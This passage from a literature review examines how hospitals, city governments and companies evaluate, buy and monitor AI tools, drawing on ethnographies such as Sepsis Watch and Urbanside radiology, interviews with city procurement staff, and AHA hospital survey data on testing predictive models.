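### The nurses' unplanned checks

The nurse's formal role was to see an alert and make a call, but the call was awkward because a nurse who had never seen the patient was raising a possible diagnosis with a senior doctor. Royer's summary of *Repairing Innovation* (2020) reports that some emergency doctors didn't regard sepsis as a priority for their department and felt that the system limited their professional discretion. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, a talk with one of the nurse practitioners and a program manager, describes how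 the nurses got doctors to listen by using their knowledge of the team's schedules and asking after the doctors to gauge their mood. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work", the effort of mending working relationships that a new technology disrupts.

Some of the repair work was also oversight. The nurses began reading the patient's full record before phoning, which the designers had not asked them to do. One described it as "due diligence" for the questions a doctor might ask. This departure from the written procedure made the checking stronger. Sendak and colleagues also found that staff may have trusted the model too much at first and adjusted with experience.

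Rasmussen's model, in which pressure to save effort pushes work toward the limit of safety, gives no reason to expect that the nurses would check the record. They probably did so because someone was listening. A nurse who phoned about a patient without reading the record could be embarrassed within seconds, whereas a person who skips a check alone at a desk may never hear about it. But because the record check was not part of the procedure, a manager who wanted faster calls could have left no time for it without knowing that it existed.

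The hospital also gave iPads to a second group of nurses, who coordinated the flow of patients through the emergency department. These nurses were too busy to use the system, but the innovation team did not learn this until a few months after the launch. *When Tech Tools Get Adopted or Ignored at Work*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes another study at the same hospital. That study looked at efforts to reduce unplanned readmissions and found that fatigue and competing priorities slow or prevent the use of promising tools.

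Hospital managers told Elish and Watkins that Sepsis Watch had dramatically improved care. The researchers wondered how much of the improvement was due to the model, since regular phone calls about sepsis would keep the disease on doctors' minds even if the alerts were inaccurate. If the calls caused most of the improvement, a team that monitored only the model's accuracy would not be monitoring the main cause.

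### How radiology managers tested AI before adopting it

*Dangers of Training & Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) is based on 11 months of fieldwork in 2019 at a large American teaching hospital, called Urbanside in the paper. The researchers followed 23 managers in the radiology department as they considered five AI tools. Most of the managers were also practising radiologists. The researchers observed 31 meetings of one to two hours each and did 22 interviews.

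At first the managers relied on a published figure called the AUC, or "area under the curve", which runs from 0 to 1. For a tool that scores patients for a disease, it is the chance that a random patient who has the disease gets a higher score than a random patient who doesn't. A tool with an AUC of 0.5 does no better than chance. Radiologists had used the measure for decades to judge diagnostic technology, so starting with it was reasonable.

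It is hard to decide who has the disease. Developers compare a tool's output with a set of answers they treat as correct, known as the *ground truth*, and in radiology those answers, or labels, often come from other radiologists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool gives the same yes-or-no answer as the labels in 95% of cases, but the labels are right in only 90%. The headline figure would be 95%, but the tool's real accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%. It is 95% if the tool differs from the labels only where they are wrong, and 85% if it differs only where they are right.

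This matters more for some tasks than others. For breast cancer, a biopsy or years of patient records can show whether a radiologist was right. There is no such test for a child's "bone age", a measure of skeletal maturity that doctors use to diagnose growth disorders. Radiologists compare an X-ray of the child's hand with pictures in an atlas, but they use different atlases and disagree with each other, and the same radiologist may give a different answer on another day.

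The managers discovered this gradually, by running pilots inside the hospital and having their own experts produce labels. In all five evaluations, they shifted their attention from the published accuracy to how uncertain and inconsistent experts in their own field were. Few buyers could repeat this, because it took months of meetings among people who could read the scans themselves. A buyer without such staff would probably have relied on the AUC. In *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, Levina, Lebovitz and Lifshitz-Assaf warn that leaders who rely on performance figures from sales materials often end up with disappointing or even risky systems.

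Two of the five tools were open-source, one came from a vendor, one from a research group affiliated with the hospital and one from an outside research group. The managers still put all five through similar phases of evaluation. At Urbanside, having qualified people who wanted to know how well the tools worked mattered more than where a tool came from. This favours the resources explanation over the strong claim about entry routes, but only for tools that the managers already knew about.

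### Why one department questioned the AI and two did not

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina also studied AI tools in daily use. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), they spent ten months and more than 500 hours with 40 Urbanside radiologists and documented over 1,000 diagnoses. The radiologists worked in three departments, one using AI to look for lung cancer, one to look for breast cancer and one to estimate bone age. In all three, radiologists formed an independent judgment before opening the AI's result, which came without reasons and differed from their judgment most of the time.

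The lung radiologists investigated disagreements with the AI by zooming in on the spot it had marked, changing the contrast, scrolling through neighbouring slices of the scan and comparing earlier scans. One found that the tool had marked three possible nodules he had not noted. He examined each, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. When the tool was out of order one afternoon, a colleague messaged and phoned a technician, put the case aside to wait, and then reluctantly finished it without the AI.

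The breast radiologists looked briefly at the AI's marks and usually dismissed them. They assessed more than 100 patients a day, at less than three minutes each, and after years of seeing the tool mark harmless tissue, most thought it was not worth the time. The bone-age radiologists looked again at the same X-ray and the same atlas, learned nothing new and generally kept their first answer. Published tests had found that their tool matched radiologists' verdict of "normal" or "abnormal" in over 95% of cases, yet at Urbanside its age estimates roughly agreed with the radiologists' in only about a third. Both figures can be correct, because two estimates can differ by a year and both be normal, but the published tests were little guide to how often the ages would agree.

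The lung and breast tools had entered by almost the same route. The hospital had bought both several years earlier as additions to imaging products from leading vendors, and both had received many updates. They used similar technology, offered no explanations and came under the same rule about an independent first reading. The entry route therefore can't explain why radiologists treated the results differently. Attitudes to AI can't either, because all three departments had welcomed it.

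Similar AI tools led to different habits among radiologists, as similar CT scanners did in Barley's study. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists are more likely to investigate when they have time, rich evidence to examine and a tool that helps with something they are unsure about. Lung radiologists worried most about missing a nodule, and their tool found nodules. Breast radiologists found it harder to judge whether an abnormality was malignant, and an unexplained mark from the tool did little to help them decide. A CT scan also gives radiologists far more to examine than a single X-ray of a hand.

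A radiologist can reject a bad mark from an AI tool without anyone learning that the tool makes such marks too often, so questioning individual results is not enough to oversee the system. Lebovitz and colleagues argue that a decision is close to fully automated when the human "in the loop" can't relate the AI's answer to their own knowledge. That would be true if people accepted the answers blindly, but the breast radiologists mostly ignored them, so the radiologists were making the decisions and the AI contributed very little. The researchers could not tell whether ignoring the AI did more harm or good because they had no long-term patient records.

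### A sales aid that became a tool of control

Managers can also change what they use a system for while it keeps working as designed. The Fox School of Business's *From worker empowerment to managerial control* summarizes Detmar Straub and colleagues' case study of a Chinese firm that introduced AI to support its salespeople. Managers gradually came to use it to watch the salespeople and, eventually, to displace them.

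A technical evaluation at the outset could have found the system accurate and useful, and the system might have stayed accurate throughout. But its purpose changed, and so did the people who needed protection. This resembles procedural drift because it happened gradually, but it doesn't fit Snook's description of a gradual change that nobody chose. Someone has to decide to use a sales aid for surveillance, even if each decision is small. Straub and colleagues recommend involving workers in the design of such systems and adopting safeguards in policy.

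Sepsis Watch shows how a limit on a tool's use can hold. Its designers had left out data from after patients moved to intensive care, and the fact sheet warned against using the model there without further evaluation. The same gap made the model unsuitable for general wards, so the team had to start a separate project when a user asked to extend it to those wards. The team regarded the original choice as a mistake because it slowed expansion, but it helped oversight by forcing people to examine the new use before it began. Data about salespeople has no such limit, because the information that helps a salesperson follow up a lead can also help a manager count how many leads they followed up.

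### Generative AI without a clear starting point

Unlike Sepsis Watch, generative AI often has no meaningful launch date, because people start, stop and change how they use it from one task to the next.

A company-wide campaign is the closest thing to a launch. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) studied a large Danish software company one year into its AI rollout. They drew on 21 interviews and five meetings, then checked their interpretations with 12 people. The company had introduced commercial chatbots, coding assistants and agents. It appointed "AI ambassadors" to speed up adoption and gave staff an "AI maturity model" for assessing their own use.

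The AI came in by a fully approved route with strong support from management, but developers were unsure of the rules and felt pressure to adopt it. They remained responsible for code they had not written, so they had to work to understand and check it. Alami and colleagues recommend that employers recognize this verification as legitimate work, define the rules more clearly and stop tying adoption expectations to individual metrics. Some developers set up deliberate routines for overseeing the AI and preserving their skills, while others resigned themselves to the strain. The researchers found little opposition to AI as such, so limited checking at a firm like this would not be a sign that staff were resisting the tools or didn't care.

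The evidence covers what developers experienced, not how many errors they caught. Still, it suggests that a formal route may not secure oversight. An employer can approve a tool centrally and leave nearly all the checking to individuals, whose targets allow no time for it.

For *The Values of Value in AI Adoption*, Cha, Wieczorek and Wong (2026) held online workshops between May and July 2025 with 15 user-experience designers from companies in the United States, Canada and South Korea, and interviewed 14 of them afterwards. The designers discussed their own experience and invented scenarios, such as an order from management to use AI or a project for a client with strict compliance rules.

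They described adoption as a continuing negotiation. Individual designers weighed speed against keeping up their skills, teams argued over who was responsible for AI-assisted work and how rigorous it was, and organizations imposed compliance requirements. If a designer tries a tool on one task, drops it for the next and returns to it a month later, it is hard to say when a review before use should happen. A checkpoint would have to be tied to a more definite event, such as a client's data leaving the company or a design going to the client.

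### Conditions for checking at more than one site

Checking lasted longest where somebody was responsible for the system. At Duke, nurses could take complaints to the two people responsible for it, who had the standing to get it changed. The Danish company had ambassadors, but their job was to promote use of the tool, not to look for its faults.

Time mattered at every site where researchers asked about it. Duke created a full-time post to support the front-line staff and moved the rapid response nurses to a unit that wanted them to do the work. The patient coordinators at Duke and the breast radiologists at Urbanside did not have this time, and they gave the AI little attention. Vendors commonly promise that AI will save time, and Lebovitz and colleagues warn that a manager who believes them may shorten the time allowed for each case, leaving staff no time to question the result.

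People also need independent evidence to check the AI's answer against. The lung radiologists had detailed scans, and the Duke nurses had the patient's record. The bone-age radiologists had only the image they had already judged. Software already existed that could highlight the parts of the X-ray behind each bone-age estimate, but Urbanside had not installed it.

An organization may let workers overrule an AI system's individual results without letting them get the system itself changed, or the reverse. A radiologist could overrule any single result. The nurses at Duke could not diagnose sepsis, but they could get the system changed through the monthly committee, and a new version of the interface followed two months into the pilot. Some workers can do neither. For *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026), 16 workers in health care, finance and management demonstrated their AI systems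 to an interviewer at their workplaces. Bank staff had to explain loan decisions made by an automated system, which held the authority to decide. Lee and colleagues call this "accountability-authority asymmetry". A customer's complaint about a refusal can help reveal a faulty model, but only if the employee who hears it can pass it to someone able to act.

### What fieldwork cannot show

At every hospital and company in these studies, someone in charge already knew about the AI, so the first of the three chances that make up lasting oversight, the chance that a reviewer sees the system at all, was close to 100%. The strong claim about entry routes depends mainly on that first chance. Fieldwork can therefore show that evaluation and monitoring vary for reasons other than the route, as they did at Urbanside, but it can't show how often a quiet route hides a system from everyone.

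This is partly because ethnographers need the organization's permission, and managers are more likely to give it for a project they have approved and are proud of. Employees who use a forbidden chatbot also have good reason to hide it from an observer. Cha and colleagues recruited designers through social media, universities and personal contacts rather than through their employers, but had to rely on what the designers told them. Three of the five workshop groups also consisted of people from the same organization.

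The sites are also few and unusually capable. Duke and Urbanside are well-resourced teaching hospitals, and Lebovitz and colleagues expect hospitals with less money and lower standards of care to use AI less carefully. Much of the evidence on Sepsis Watch comes from people who built it. Boag and colleagues describe how the project overlooked nursing leaders, but they interviewed only the innovation team and no nurses. Urbanside's radiologists often explained their reasoning aloud to trainees while a researcher took notes, and being watched may have led some to examine the AI's results more carefully than they would have alone.

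The Duke project had an ethics review, a silent trial, an outside board, two owners and a monthly committee. Because events happened only one way, even a perfect observer could not have seen whether the checking would have survived if one of them had been missing.

Fieldwork is also slow. Researchers began observing radiologists' daily use of AI tools in January 2019 and published three years later. Those tools could not change without fresh regulatory approval, so what the researchers saw one month still held the next. An AI agent may behave differently after an update that nobody at the workplace requested. In a Utah pilot reported by Scientific American, a chatbot with some ability to act on its own renews prescriptions, despite physician associations' objections to removing human oversight. An ethnographer who began observing such a system today could easily publish after its operators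 had replaced it.

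## Interviews with public buyers of AI

Ethnographers mostly study AI that managers have already accepted. Employees who handle purchasing see AI at an earlier stage, though they hear about some systems too late. The most direct study of whether the entry route determines oversight is by Johnson and colleagues, who interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most worked in IT or innovation departments, and the others included procurement specialists and a human resources specialist.

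Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The researchers asked people to describe an AI purchase in their city step by step, and then the main difficulties. They defined AI broadly, as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, so the answers covered gunshot detectors and school bus routing as well as chatbots. They also read the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where they could get them, mainly to check what people had told them.

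### Six steps, and the routes that skip them

A full tender in these cities had up to six steps. It began with *planning*, when an employee identified a use for AI. The city then issued a *solicitation*, which described its needs and invited vendors to bid. During *review and award*, staff scored the bids. In one city, ten evaluators gave each vendor between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan, then met to choose three vendors for live demonstrations. *Contract negotiation* settled the price, who would pay if someone sued the city for bias, and how much support the vendor had to provide. When one city struggled to reach its vendor, it discovered that the contract allowed it five phone calls. In some cities the council then voted on the contract, a step called *legislation*. The last step was *deployment*, when staff began to use the system.

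An employee who buys a subscription with a purchasing card can go almost straight from planning to deployment. Nobody invites bids, scores them or negotiates, so the city accepts the vendor's standard terms. Free online tools and donations, such as Palantir's to New Orleans, usually skip the same steps because a price of zero is below any purchasing threshold. A city that "piggybacks" on another government's contract skips the solicitation and often leaves the terms unchanged.

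These shortcuts matter more for AI than for other goods because cities had put their new safeguards into the steps the shortcuts skip. The most common reform was to add AI questions to the solicitation and AI clauses to the contract, such as a right to audit the system's performance. A vendor that never bids or negotiates doesn't have to answer the questions or accept the clauses.

In a full tender, cities had to sign a contract before they could use a system behind a vendor's paywall, so evaluators judged proposals and demonstrations and generally could not try the system on the city's own work. Three employees regretted how they had negotiated a contract after the AI turned out to cause harm. A cheap tool is easier to try before committing to it, and one city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. Routes that avoid a full tender make it less likely that a reviewer sees a system, but they could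 make it easier to test the system locally if a reviewer takes part.

### Why cities used price to measure risk

Olivia, a procurement director (participants chose their own pseudonyms), explained that cost thresholds exist to "triage risk" by treating the most expensive projects as the riskiest. This is sensible for desks or road salt, where the main dangers are waste and corruption, and both tend to grow with the amount spent.

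The harm that AI can do depends much more on the data people give it and the decisions they base on it than on its price. Adrian, an IT director, recalled an employee who used a free transcription tool that collected data without proper consent. The tool could have exposed residents' information or confidential government business, and the vendor could then have used that data to improve its models.

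Subscriptions can also stay under a review threshold while reaching many people. Suppose, with invented figures, that a city reviews purchases above $10,000 a year. Forty caseworkers could each have a chatbot at $20 a month, for a total of $9,600 a year, and nobody outside their office would need to approve it.

Price influenced both what cities bought and what they reviewed. Several employees described deciding against an AI system because it cost too much, while low prices attracted others. A budget can therefore screen out expensive tools and let through cheap ones regardless of how dangerous they are.

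### Two cities with opposite rules

In Adrian's city, departments such as the police had long managed their own technology and did not have to consult IT before buying it. IT often learned of purchases below the threshold only afterward. Mari, an IT manager in another city, said that anything involving a company there went through a central procurement review, and that even a donation needed a contract and a description of the work.

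A free tool from a vendor gets a review in Mari's city but may get none in Adrian's. Both cities have more than 500,000 residents, so size does not obviously explain the difference. The explanation seems to be a rule in Mari's city. Because a rule is a form of policy, this counts against the strong claim that the route matters more than policy. But the rule works by adding a checkpoint to the route itself, and in Adrian's city, which has no such rule for small purchases, the route still makes a large difference to who finds out about a tool. The cleanest test of the strong claim would compare different routes within one city, whereas this comparison looks at roughly the same route in two cities.

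Buyers also have some choice of route. Johnson, Silva and Heidari (2025), in *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, report that many city employees find tenders inefficient and cumbersome and use other routes instead. Some buyers who choose a purchasing card may be in a hurry and would resist questions on any route. If so, the buyers account for part of the difference in oversight between routes, and interviews cannot show how much.

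### AI reviews outside the purchasing process

Three of the seven cities had set up an AI review that did not depend on a tender. An employee who wanted an AI tool filled in a form or opened a ticket, and IT specialists looked at the risks. Some cities sorted tools by risk so that reviewers could spend their limited time on the dangerous ones. One employee said that a low-risk request could get approval by the next day. Another city required further risk assessment, rules for use, additional reporting and regular monitoring after launch for high-risk systems. Because a request triggered the review, whatever the tool's price, it could cover free tools.

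Reviewers still had to find out that someone wanted a tool. Hana's city built its AI review into an online purchasing system it had used for years, and Hana was "pretty confident" the system would catch any AI. Few of the other cities had such a centralized system. Their IT staff got involved only once a formal solicitation began, so an AI review there would miss whatever the purchasing process missed.

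*Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025), the research team's guide for local governments, collects practices from the cities for finding more of the missing tools. These include a checkbox in the purchasing software for anything that involves AI, a ticket that employees must submit before they use any AI tool for work, and an anonymous survey about tools already in use. The checkbox works only if someone makes a purchase request and knows that the product contains AI. Employees can bypass the ticket by opening a free website without telling anyone. Staff have less reason to hide things in an anonymous survey, but reviewers cannot learn from it whom to contact. The guide does not measure how many tools any of these methods catch.

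A reviewer who finds a tool also needs the power to refuse it. Rebecca was an IT leader in a city whose council had adopted a policy that made AI review a required approval. When a vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary", she turned the purchase down. Reviewers in some other cities could not influence the final decision, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

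### What vendors tell buyers

Vendors often cited intellectual property when they refused to answer questions. Employees told Johnson and colleagues that they could not find out whether training data contained copyrighted material or whether the vendor would train its models on city data. Three had asked for accuracy figures by demographic group and had not received them. Other vendors were open. One explained where its autonomous drones were inaccurate, and the city changed its rules to keep them out of those environments.

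Buyers lacked some information because nobody asked for it. One team bought a chatbot service without considering that it might give false answers, and never discussed this with the vendor. Asking did not always help. Jennifer, a privacy manager, said her department requested performance figures but did not know which values would be good enough.

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI FactSheet, a set of 23 open questions that the GovAI Coalition, a network of US public bodies, wrote for vendors. The researchers interviewed nine people who worked for vendors and ten public employees, and analysed 39 completed FactSheets. Of these, 21 contained no performance results, although 18 of the 21 mentioned some kind of measure. In 22, the vendor disclosed little or nothing about training data.

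Even when vendors gave performance figures, buyers could do little with them. One vendor reported 90% accuracy "based on internal testing", and no vendor reported a test on a publicly available dataset. Another, when asked about performance, reported how much time its product saved on writing reports, which is useful but does not show whether the reports are correct.

Completed FactSheets are public and searchable, and vendors partly treat them as advertising. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Vendors also worry about legal risk and competitors. Some buyers ask for very little information. A city finance specialist told the researchers that technical detail didn't matter as long as the product solved the problem.

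Kuehnert and colleagues argue that a FactSheet works better as the start of a conversation than as a test. If a vendor writes that humans review its system for bias, the buyer can ask who does this and how often. A tender puts the buyer in contact with someone who wants the sale and so has a reason to reply, whereas an employee who signs up for a free account usually has nobody to ask.

### Who monitors the system after the purchase

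Vendors often supplied no performance evaluations after a city started using their systems. Hana's department wanted to know whether its gunshot detection system was still effective, but the vendor provided neither results nor advice on how to test it, so Hana and her colleagues had to develop their own measures.

Four of the 19 employees, all from large cities, described evaluating systems themselves. This fits the explanation that oversight depends on resources, although four people are very few and some may have worked for the same city. Seven employees thought that vendors should do the monitoring and audits. But a vendor has little incentive to report that its own product is failing, which is partly why Hugo, a chief information officer, preferred the city to set the criteria.

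Buyers could also lose control of software they had already approved. Vendors added AI under existing contracts, and six employees had struggled to switch off AI features in software their city needed. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. A city can stop a system this way, but it can replace a meeting app more easily than the software that runs its offices.

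### What a buyer can check when the vendor controls the model

A buyer may have the staff and data to monitor a system but be unable to change the model. In a study of dropout predictions at an Ontario college, McConvey and colleagues tested what such a buyer can do. Earlier fieldwork there found that staff could see little of how the purchased platform prepared its data and could not change the algorithms it selected.

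The researchers could not experiment on the college's working model, so they built a replica from its records and then treated it as sealed. They trained the replica on half of the 168,550 records, used a quarter to calibrate the scores and configure six adjustments, and kept the last 42,138 for testing.

When the replica flagged a student who would have succeeded anyway, it wasted an adviser's time and might stigmatize the student. Struggling students it missed never appeared on an adviser's list. Among students who went on to be unsuccessful, it missed 44% of domestic students and 56% of international students before the six adjustments.

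No adjustment could make such a system fair in every sense. Suppose that 80% of women and 60% of men complete their programs. A system that made no mistakes would flag the 20% of women and 40% of men who would not finish. If the college required it to flag men and women at the same rate, it would have to make mistakes.

The researchers applied each adjustment separately to age, gender and residency:

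| Adjustment | How it works | What shifted |
|---|---|---|
| GetFair | Chooses one new cut-off score for everyone | The system missed 50% of struggling domestic students, up from 44%, with almost no change for international students |
| Decoupled classifiers | Recalibrates the scores separately for each group | 23 predictions changed for age, and none for gender or residency |
| Reject option | Changes borderline predictions to favour the smallest group | International students' lead in predicted success grew from 16 to 21 percentage points |
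| Modification with bias scores | Reverses predictions that have a high estimated bias | The system missed 84% of struggling women, up from 56%, and 73% of struggling men, up from 41% |
| Bias mitigation | Replaces predictions in the smallest group that seem to depend on group membership | The system missed 77% of struggling international students, up from 56% |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | Sets cut-offs that aim to predict success for half of each group | The system missed far fewer struggling students but flagged about half of everyone |

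Flagging half of all students is not much help to a college. With 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term.

McConvey and colleagues use the term *fairness theatre* for adjustments that make the figures on a dashboard look more equal while the mistakes that affect students stay the same or get worse. The bias-score method did this for gender. It correctly predicted success for more than 99% of the women and men who succeeded, which nearly closed the gender gap in that rate, but it did so by predicting success for over 90% of all women and men. As a result, many struggling students dropped off the advisers' lists.

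The researchers' versions of reject option and bias mitigation assumed that the smallest group was the disadvantaged one, so both methods favoured international students, who already had the higher rate of predicted success. The researchers reran both methods in favour of the group with the lowest predicted success rate. Reject option narrowed the gap to about 9 points, but the system missed more struggling domestic students. Bias mitigation changed no predictions.

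The results suggest that vendor control is a bigger obstacle to repairing a system than to finding its faults. A college that has the scores, the students' outcomes and their group membership can count the students the system misses without looking inside the model. It can then hire more advisers, move the cut-off or stop using the scores, but it cannot change the design that produced them. Counting them is complicated, though, because outcomes take years to arrive and a flagged student who succeeds because an adviser helped will look like a false alarm. This college had no record of which students had received help.

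The experiment cannot show how much of the problem comes from the purchase, because it includes no version in which the college controls the model. Some of the trade-offs are mathematical and would remain in a system the college built itself. The replica's predictions may also differ from the real platform's, and the researchers had no production figures to compare them with.

### How far the interviews reach

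Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities most often acquire AI outside a formal tender. That is plausible, but the researchers did not count purchases, and 19 interviews cannot establish what share of AI arrives that way. One employee believed their city had never bought anything related to AI, while colleagues said it had. The interviewers also asked directly about donations, research partnerships and free tools, so those routes were bound to come up. The evidence on cost thresholds is stronger, because the researchers learned from the interviews that the thresholds mattered and then looked up each city's rules in its handbook.

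The researchers recruited through personal contacts, starting with people they knew in four cities, who introduced them to people in three more. This helped employees to speak openly, but it skewed the sample towards large cities. Ten of the 19 employees worked for cities with more than 500,000 residents and only three for cities with fewer than 200,000. Employees in smaller cities were less likely to know about outside help, so oversight in a typical local government may be weaker than these accounts suggest.

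Comparable evidence is limited. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier research on public buyers in Kenya, Uganda and the US federal government, which reported gaps in workers' knowledge of AI risks and a lack of clear standards. Those findings support the explanation based on resources more than the one based on routes. Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed companies only as sellers. Three of the four authors had also worked on the city study, so the two studies are not independent. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws on 16 interviews in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector, but it covers why individuals use AI, not who buys or checks it. None of these studies shows how private companies buy AI.

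The city interviews ended in June 2024, before AI agents were common. The workplace tools employees mentioned were chatbots, coding assistants, and image and voice generators. A review at the time of purchase suits a product that changes little afterward. But an agent can install a free skill or connect to a new server after approval without creating a purchase request, so nothing would prompt a review, even in the centralized system in Hana's city.

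## Surveys of hospitals and employees

Interviews with 19 city employees can show how a purchase escapes review, but not how often. Much larger samples are available for US hospitals. The American Hospital Association (AHA), their trade group, regularly sends the chief executive of every hospital a survey on information technology, and asks that the person who knows most about the hospital's health IT complete it. Since 2023 the survey has covered predictive models, which estimate the likelihood of events such as a patient developing sepsis or missing an appointment. Hospitals report who developed their models and whether they tested them on their own patients' data. Researchers can therefore study whether testing depends on where the models came from or on what the hospital can afford.

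### Which hospitals tested their models in 2023

In January 2025, Paige Nong, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, and her colleagues published one of the first national analyses of hospitals' use of predictive models in the journal Health Affairs, based on a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that 65% of the hospitals used such models. Of those, 61% evaluated the models' accuracy locally, and 44% checked for bias, such as a model making more mistakes for some groups of patients than for others. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* adds that 79% of the hospitals using models had some from the vendor of their electronic health records, 59% from another company and 54% from their own staff. Many hospitals had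 more than one source, so these shares overlap.

Local evaluation was more common in hospitals that built models, had high operating margins or belonged to a system of several hospitals. Hospitals that built models tested more than those that bought them, even though they had no purchase to review, which is evidence against the idea that purchase reviews produce testing. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* quotes the researchers' explanation that building and testing a model take similar technical skills. If so, the link between building and testing reflects resources at least as much as the route.

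*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a government analysis of the same survey, found that 63% of hospitals that used predictive AI had tested all or most of their models for accuracy and another 17% had tested some or a few, so about 80% had tested at least one. Nong's 61% is so close to the 63% that it almost certainly counts only hospitals that tested all or most of their models, which would mean that the other 39% includes hospitals that tested fewer.

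Testing also varied with the models' purpose. Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals using models to predict risks for inpatients were the most likely to test them locally, while those using them for billing or outpatient follow-up were less likely to. This fits the explanation that organizations examine dangerous systems more closely, but hospitals may misjudge the danger. At the University of California, San Francisco, clinicians examined a scheduling tool that used characteristics such as ethnicity, financial class and body mass index to predict which patients would miss appointments. The software double-booked those patients' slots, so a patient who did turn up could get less time with a clinician. The health system decided to offer likely no-shows flexible times, telehealth and help with transport instead. Billing and scheduling were the fastest-growing uses. Among hospitals with predictive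 AI, the share using it for billing rose from 36% to 61% between 2023 and 2024.

### Testing and monitoring in 2024

In the 2024 survey, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated at least a few models for accuracy and 74% for bias, while 79% had done some evaluation or monitoring after launch. Chang and colleagues found that smaller shares had done this for all or most of their models: 71% for accuracy, 57% for bias and 58% for evaluation or monitoring after launch. The accuracy and bias figures were higher than in 2023, when the survey had no question about monitoring.

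In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) found that 46.7% of hospitals that used models did all three checks on most or all of them, and 32.6% did none of the checks to that extent. The second group includes hospitals that tested some of their models, so the share that tested none is smaller than 32.6%.

Many respondents did not know whether their hospital had done this work: 15% answered "don't know" on accuracy, 21% on bias and 18% on monitoring. The notes to the figures imply that these answers belong to the same totals as the 82%, 74% and 79% that reported doing this work. If so, only about 3% to 5% reported no testing or monitoring. Each respondent was supposed to be the person who knew the most about the hospital's IT. Yet only 3% of hospitals chose "none of the above" when asked who was accountable for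 evaluating models, and 66% had a committee or task force for predictive AI. Assigning responsibility does not seem to guarantee that IT leaders know whether anyone did the work.

The results for different kinds of hospital allow a rough comparison of the route with resources. All the figures are shares of model-using hospitals in 2024, and the last two columns count those that tested or monitored all or most of their models:

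| Hospitals | Built some models | Tested for accuracy | Monitored after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a multi-hospital system | 55% | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 23% | 41% | 38% |
| Leading records vendor | 56% | 80% | 63% |
| Other records vendors | 38% | 52% | 49% |
| For-profit | 43% | 83% | 81% |
| Non-profit | 54% | 72% | 56% |
| Government-owned | 35% | 53% | 48% |

Independent hospitals lagged behind hospitals in systems on every measure, and the gap grew. On accuracy testing, they trailed by 22 percentage points in 2023 and by 35 a year later. A system can employ one team to test a model for all its members, a resource independent hospitals lack.

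Hospitals that used Epic, the leading records vendor, fit the claim about entry routes less well. Epic's sepsis model is well known for raising concerns when outsiders tested it. In 2024, among hospitals that used models, 90% of those with Epic's records system had models from their records vendor, compared with 59% of those with other systems. Epic's customers tested much more than other vendors' customers, though they should have tested less if models that come with the software tended to go untested. They were also more likely to build models in 2024, which might explain the difference. But in 2023 they had been less likely to build models than other vendors' customers (50% against 59%) and still more likely to test for accuracy (69% against 53%).

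For-profit hospitals changed the most. The share that built some of their own models fell from 83% to 43% in a year, while the share that tested for accuracy barely changed, from 85% to 83%. Among government-owned hospitals, the share that built models rose from 26% to 35%, while the share that tested fell from 55% to 53%. If building models were the main cause of testing, the two shares should have risen or fallen together. This evidence is suggestive at best, because only 222 for-profit hospitals took part in 2024, and many for-profit hospitals belong to large chains, where a decision at one head office can change the answers for dozens of them. The hospitals that responded also differed from year to year.

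Users don't have to build models to test them. In 2024, 71% of users tested all or most of their models for accuracy, but only 50% had built any. Even if every builder did this testing, about a fifth of users must have tested models built entirely by others.

### What the 2025 survey adds

The newest results are in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), which analyses 2,203 hospitals' answers to the 2025 survey. The study reports nothing about local testing, bias checks or monitoring, and the survey questions it prints cover only whether hospitals used AI, what for and who developed it. The 2025 survey may have included other questions, but the testing figures for 2024 remain the most recent in this series of studies.

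AI use grew quickly in the meantime. In 2025, 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI, 69% used predictive AI and 77% used generative AI. The authors describe the 77% as more than double the 2024 rate of 32%, but the 2024 figure counted only generative AI integrated with the hospital's records system. Use on that measure nearly doubled, to 61% in 2025. The most common application was the AI scribe, which 73% of hospitals used.

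Hospitals also tended to get generative AI from different sources than predictive AI. Among hospitals that used generative AI, 85% had tools from an outside company other than their records vendor, 61% had tools from the vendor and 29% had developed some themselves. For predictive AI, the shares were 68%, 74% and 55%. If testing does depend on having built something, the shift to generative AI could reduce testing, because fewer hospitals build it. But Richwine and colleagues think "self-developed" most often means that a hospital modified a commercial model, for example by writing its own prompts. That takes much less skill than training a sepsis model, so a hospital could count as a builder in 2025 without having anyone who can test a model properly.

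Everson and colleagues compared hospitals that already had generative AI in their records systems in 2024 with those that planned to add it within a year, adjusting for characteristics such as size, ownership and finances. Hospitals that had predictive models from their records vendor were 22.4 percentage points more likely to be in the first group than those that got models only from elsewhere. Hospitals that did all three checks on most of their predictive models were 12.1 points less likely to be in the first group than those that did one check.

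This supports part of the claim about entry routes. A tool that comes with existing software can arrive before a cautious hospital would have chosen to adopt it. Some hospitals may also have waited because they were careful. The checks in this analysis were on predictive models, so it doesn't show whether the early adopters tested their generative tools.

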